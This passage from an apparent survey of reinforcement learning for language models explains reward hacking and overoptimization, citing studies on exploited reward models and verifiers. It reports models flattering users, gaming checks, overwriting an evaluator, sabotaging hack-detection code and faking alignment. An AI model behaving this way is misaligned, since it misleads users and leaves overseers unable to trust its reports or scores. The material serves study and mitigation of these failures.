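| RLVR, short answers | Questions with reliable answers | Minutes per rollout | Compute | Problems the policy solves only sometimes |
| RLVR, agents | Environments, tests and often model graders | Often about an hour per rollout, plus sandboxes | Compute or environments | New environments of the right difficulty |

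## How models exploit learned rewards and checks

More training compute helps only while a higher reward still means a better response. If responses can score well without being good, training may make them more common, a problem called reward hacking. With a learned reward, the damage usually builds up gradually, which researchers call overoptimization.

### How far to trust a reward model

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the true reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used PPO to train a policy on the smaller models' scores.

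The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the true reward followed this curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty) sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying several curves, not by deriving it. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it gives:

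| KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log *d*, so the reward peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), which is 2.72 here. The reward returns to its starting level at *d* = *e*^(α/β). Whatever the values of α and β, that is 2.72 times the value of *d* at the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

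Such a fall could happen if the better birthday apologies in the training pairs were also slightly longer, so that the reward model learned to score longer apologies somewhat higher. At first, the policy could raise its score by writing apologies that admit the mistake. Once every apology did that, adding words would be one of the few ways left to score higher.

Random scoring errors alone wouldn't cause true quality to fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points higher are then 1 point better on average, so choosing higher-scoring responses always raises expected true quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other structure, such as becoming worse on responses unlike those in the training data.

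Larger reward models did better, and the difference was almost entirely in β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

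The KL penalty was less useful than its usual justification suggests, because it didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model. Its effect was like stopping training earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The law doesn't show clearly how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. In their model, training amounts to picking the best of many random candidates. The best of *n* draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average. Both *M* and *K* limit how many candidates the policy can effectively choose between.

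Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log *M*. This raises the achievable gain by only 41% and doubles the KL divergence worth allowing.

To test this, the researchers treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, but a curve in plain log *M* explained 99.0%. The data support steeply diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The experiments also only selected or reweighted existing responses, so the numbers may not carry over to policy training. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO moves much further from the starting model than selection does for the same gain.

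### DPO overoptimizes too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can also get worse with too much optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

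Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

In RLHF, a PPO policy keeps producing new responses, and the reward model may overrate some of them. Offline DPO produces none during training, but likelihood displacement can still move probability to responses that nobody has compared.

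The decline was hard to detect from training statistics. For DPO, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs both had little relationship to the win rate, so someone has to sample responses from several checkpoints and judge them.

### Length and flattery

Length is the best-known feature that policies exploit. Raters often choose longer responses, and both reward models and DPO easily learn this preference. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' responses kept getting longer after their win rate stopped improving. In their own experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models and in models held close to their starting point. They suggest a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

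Penalizing length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the models still overoptimized, possibly more than before. When length is penalized, a policy can exploit other features.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is harder to fix because raters may prefer it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants. For example, they tended to give up a correct answer when the user questioned it. In an existing set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. A reward model that learns this preference is predicting its raters' choices accurately, so more labels from the same raters would only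 reinforce the preference.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

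Automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update. This is the company's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment. It fits Sharma and colleagues' findings, since a thumbs-up measures whether someone liked a reply, not whether it helped them.

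### Why the kind of verifier error matters

Random verifier errors mostly slow training down. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared them with errors that a policy can learn to trigger. They took a task that a program can check exactly, adding and subtracting long decimals, and planted known errors in the verifier. After training two models with a version of GRPO, they measured accuracy with the exact check:

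| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

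The models had started at 20.6% and 16.2%, so the "python" error left both far worse than before training.

The two trigger words had different effects because they were accompanied by different behavior in the rest of the response. A model could open with "Certainly" and then solve the problem as usual. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every reward was 1, so the GRPO advantages shrank to zero and learning stalled. With "python", the models learned to write code, which they couldn't run, and then make up its output. Training reinforced the made-up answers until the models had almost stopped solving the problem.

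Egashira and colleagues measure this with their "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. In the earlier group of eight solutions to the counting question, the two correct ones each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong solution therefore has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong solutions has one of −0.58.

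They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because the policy stopped using them before it could learn to exploit them.

The same bug can therefore ruin one model without affecting another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well as with a perfect verifier. The reward also has to be consistent for a model to learn the exploit. The base models didn't learn it when "python" earned a reward only half the time.

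A verifier's error rate at the start of training can be a misleading guide to how much damage it will do. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and another accepted only those that were off in one direction. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first but did more damage, apparently because it trained the policy to err consistently in that direction. Another verifier had a high initial error rate because it rejected every answer written in English, which was nearly all of them, but Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning.

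These errors were artificial, but policies have also found natural ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run judged by a language model, in which 94% of the policy's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### Passing the check without finding the rule

A model can also exploit a verifier that has no bugs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles that describe a set of trains and the direction each one travels. The model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it gives the correct direction for each one. A response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no general rule.

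To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and changed nothing else, so a real rule would still work but a list of the old names would not.

Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had all gone through RLVR, often gave lists. Gupta and Joshi report that one of them did so up to 74% of the time on the hard puzzles. Models without RLVR, including GPT-4o, never did. The models gave 458 lists on the harder half of the puzzles and 40 on the easier half. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort and 84 at its highest.

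Some responses put the names inside something that looked like a rule. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model was prompted for a rule, so it wrote its list as one.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o can't show that RLVR was responsible, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore trained two identical base models with the same RLVR recipe and changed only the verifier. The reward under the original check rose above the rate of real solutions partway through training, and the gap kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when the check renamed the trains. This is good evidence that the verifier caused the behaviour, though only for one type of puzzle.

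Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar flaw in a task where the model had to name the factors behind a decision to allow or block an access request. An exact verifier could identify which factors mattered, but the training reward checked only whether the named factors were enough to determine the decision. Naming every factor always passes that check. The measured reward ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late response, the model named eight factors when three decided the case. Training on the exact verifier's reward raised the true score to 0.871.

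### When weak tests do little harm

Models don't always exploit errors in their rewards. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One version got its rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate suite with about 105 per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, partly by rewarding programs with real bugs.

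On new tasks, however, the model trained with stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the other version, and the true gap was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Wrongly accepted programs were about as common at the start of training as at the end. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests.

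This is probably because one trick passes every time in the train puzzles, while a gap in one MBPP task's tests lets through a particular wrong program but doesn't help on the next task. The runs were also short, at 400 steps, and the models were small. A more capable model trained for longer might find a trick that works across tasks, such as tampering with the tests.

### What hacking does beyond the task

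In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which gives evidence that learning to cheat at coding can make a model behave worse in general. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about possible hacks, through documents or prompts, and then trained it in coding environments they knew to be hackable, taken from Anthropic's production training. Once the model had learned to hack, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting hacks, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

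RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained in agent tasks. Because the researchers told the model about the hacks and chose vulnerable environments, the study shows that hacking can have these effects, but not how often it does. The finding may also not apply to Zhang's kind of error, because a model that writes a buggy program and happens to pass weak tests hasn't learned anything about cheating.

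A model could also learn to aim at whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model looks the same as one that does what its developer intends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about graders' and developers' preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the graders' preferences or the leadership's.

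They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

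The late version followed the grader much more closely. The pattern was similar, though weaker on some tasks, when the documents were about harmless matters of coding style. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to hack. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and the trained version shifted 86.

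The o3 versions in these tests aren't the model that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other difference between the documents affected the results. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. In these checks, which used short coding tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

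Varied training might make this behaviour more common, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, while a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there.

*Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate, even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. This is a hypothesis about real models, not a measurement of them. If it is right, adding new environments would make narrow tricks less useful and reward-seeking more useful.

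### Can models hack verifiable rewards?

Some researchers have said that verifiable rewards can't be hacked. Gupta and Joshi cite one paper that calls exact answer matching "unhackable" and a survey that argues RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy can't exploit a compiler or a proof checker.

Rule-based checkers for short maths answers accept very few wrong ones, which leaves a policy little to exploit. Persuasive wording also has no effect on a compiler or proof checker. But a compiler only checks whether a program compiles, and the reward usually comes from tests. Helff and colleagues' verifier did exactly what its designers had specified, and the policy still learned to pass it without finding a rule.

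The policy sometimes has access to the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In another, reinforcement learning alone led to this kind of tampering in only two of eight cases, so access doesn't always lead to hacking. A verifiable reward is hard to hack when the check is exact, covers everything the developer wants and can't be tampered with by the policy. Checks on short maths answers come close to meeting these conditions if only the answer matters.

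Learned rewards and checks fail in different ways:

| | Reward model | DPO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the flaw arises | Errors on unfamiliar responses, or raters' own biases | Comparisons that leave most responses unconstrained | A bug, or a check that covers only part of the task |
| What the developer sees | A rising score | A falling loss | A rising pass rate, sometimes close to 100% |
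| What exposes it | New human judgements | New human judgements | A stricter check, or reading accepted responses |
| Usual repair | New comparisons, a better reward model or less training | New comparisons or less training | A corrected check and another run |

Once someone has found a flaw in a verifier, it is often easier to fix than a flaw in a reward model. A developer can rewrite the check, rescore old responses and see what changes. Correcting a reward model that scores flattery too highly requires new labels, collected with different instructions or from different raters. But a verifier's flaw can also do damage faster, because a trick that always earns full reward gives the policy a very clear signal.

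None of these flaws is visible in the rewards alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for verifiers that accept every correct response and some wrong ones. A verifier could accept exactly the same responses in two cases, with all of them correct in one case and some wrong in the other. The policy would get the same rewards and make the same updates in both, so the complete training record would be the same too.

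So no method based only on that record, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also risking correct ones. The proof doesn't cover a monitor that knows more about the task, such as a reader who can see that a list of train names isn't a rule.

### Remedies and their limits

For learned rewards, the simplest remedy is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. This requires fresh judgements during training, because the reward model's own score doesn't show when the true reward peaks. A larger reward model and more comparisons delay that peak, with diminishing returns. Averaging several reward models also helps, because they don't all make the same mistakes. But they share some mistakes, and a 2023 study cited by Aouad and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

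Developers can test a verifier before using it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) automatically generated wrong responses and looked for ones that a verifier accepted but a stricter version rejected. A deliberately weak maths checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and further checks cut it to zero.

Stricter checkers can fail to parse more responses. When Ray tried existing checkers on 100 responses, one accepted 10 of the 60 that broke the stricter rules and failed to parse 10% of all responses. Another accepted none of the 60 but failed to parse 24%. The second checker still accepted all 40 correct responses in this test, but a policy that writes correct answers in other formats might not be rewarded for them. These were small experiments with simple tasks, and they can only find the kinds of error that someone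 thought to generate.

An audit can also suggest what will go wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements and a short trial run predicted the type of failure, but the amount of damage varied between repeated experiments. Their audit needs an exact verifier for comparison, which most tasks lack. Zhang sampled solutions from the model before training and checked them against the larger set of tests. The results predicted fairly well which tasks would give false rewards (a correlation of 0.80), but not whether those rewards would harm the model.

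Another option is to occasionally use a more accurate verifier that takes more resources to run. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it once every 10 steps mostly fixed the errors that had caused a plateau. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger in its responses but also learned to solve the problem, so the less accurate verifier eventually accepted every response and only the accurate one provided a training signal.

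Moya and colleagues instead check a sample of accepted responses for correctness and use the results to adjust each update. The adjustment makes wrong responses less likely and correct ones more likely, as long as it outweighs the faulty verifier's effect. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall. The method depends on the checks being right, and when each response takes an expert hours to check, even a small sample requires a lot of expert time.

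MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to counter the wider effects of hacking with inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. The model still hacked, but most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared, presumably because the model no longer learned to associate hacking with breaking the rules. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial fix, citing later work in which such training still generalized badly. They also warn that penalizing a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may only teach it what graders reward in that situation.
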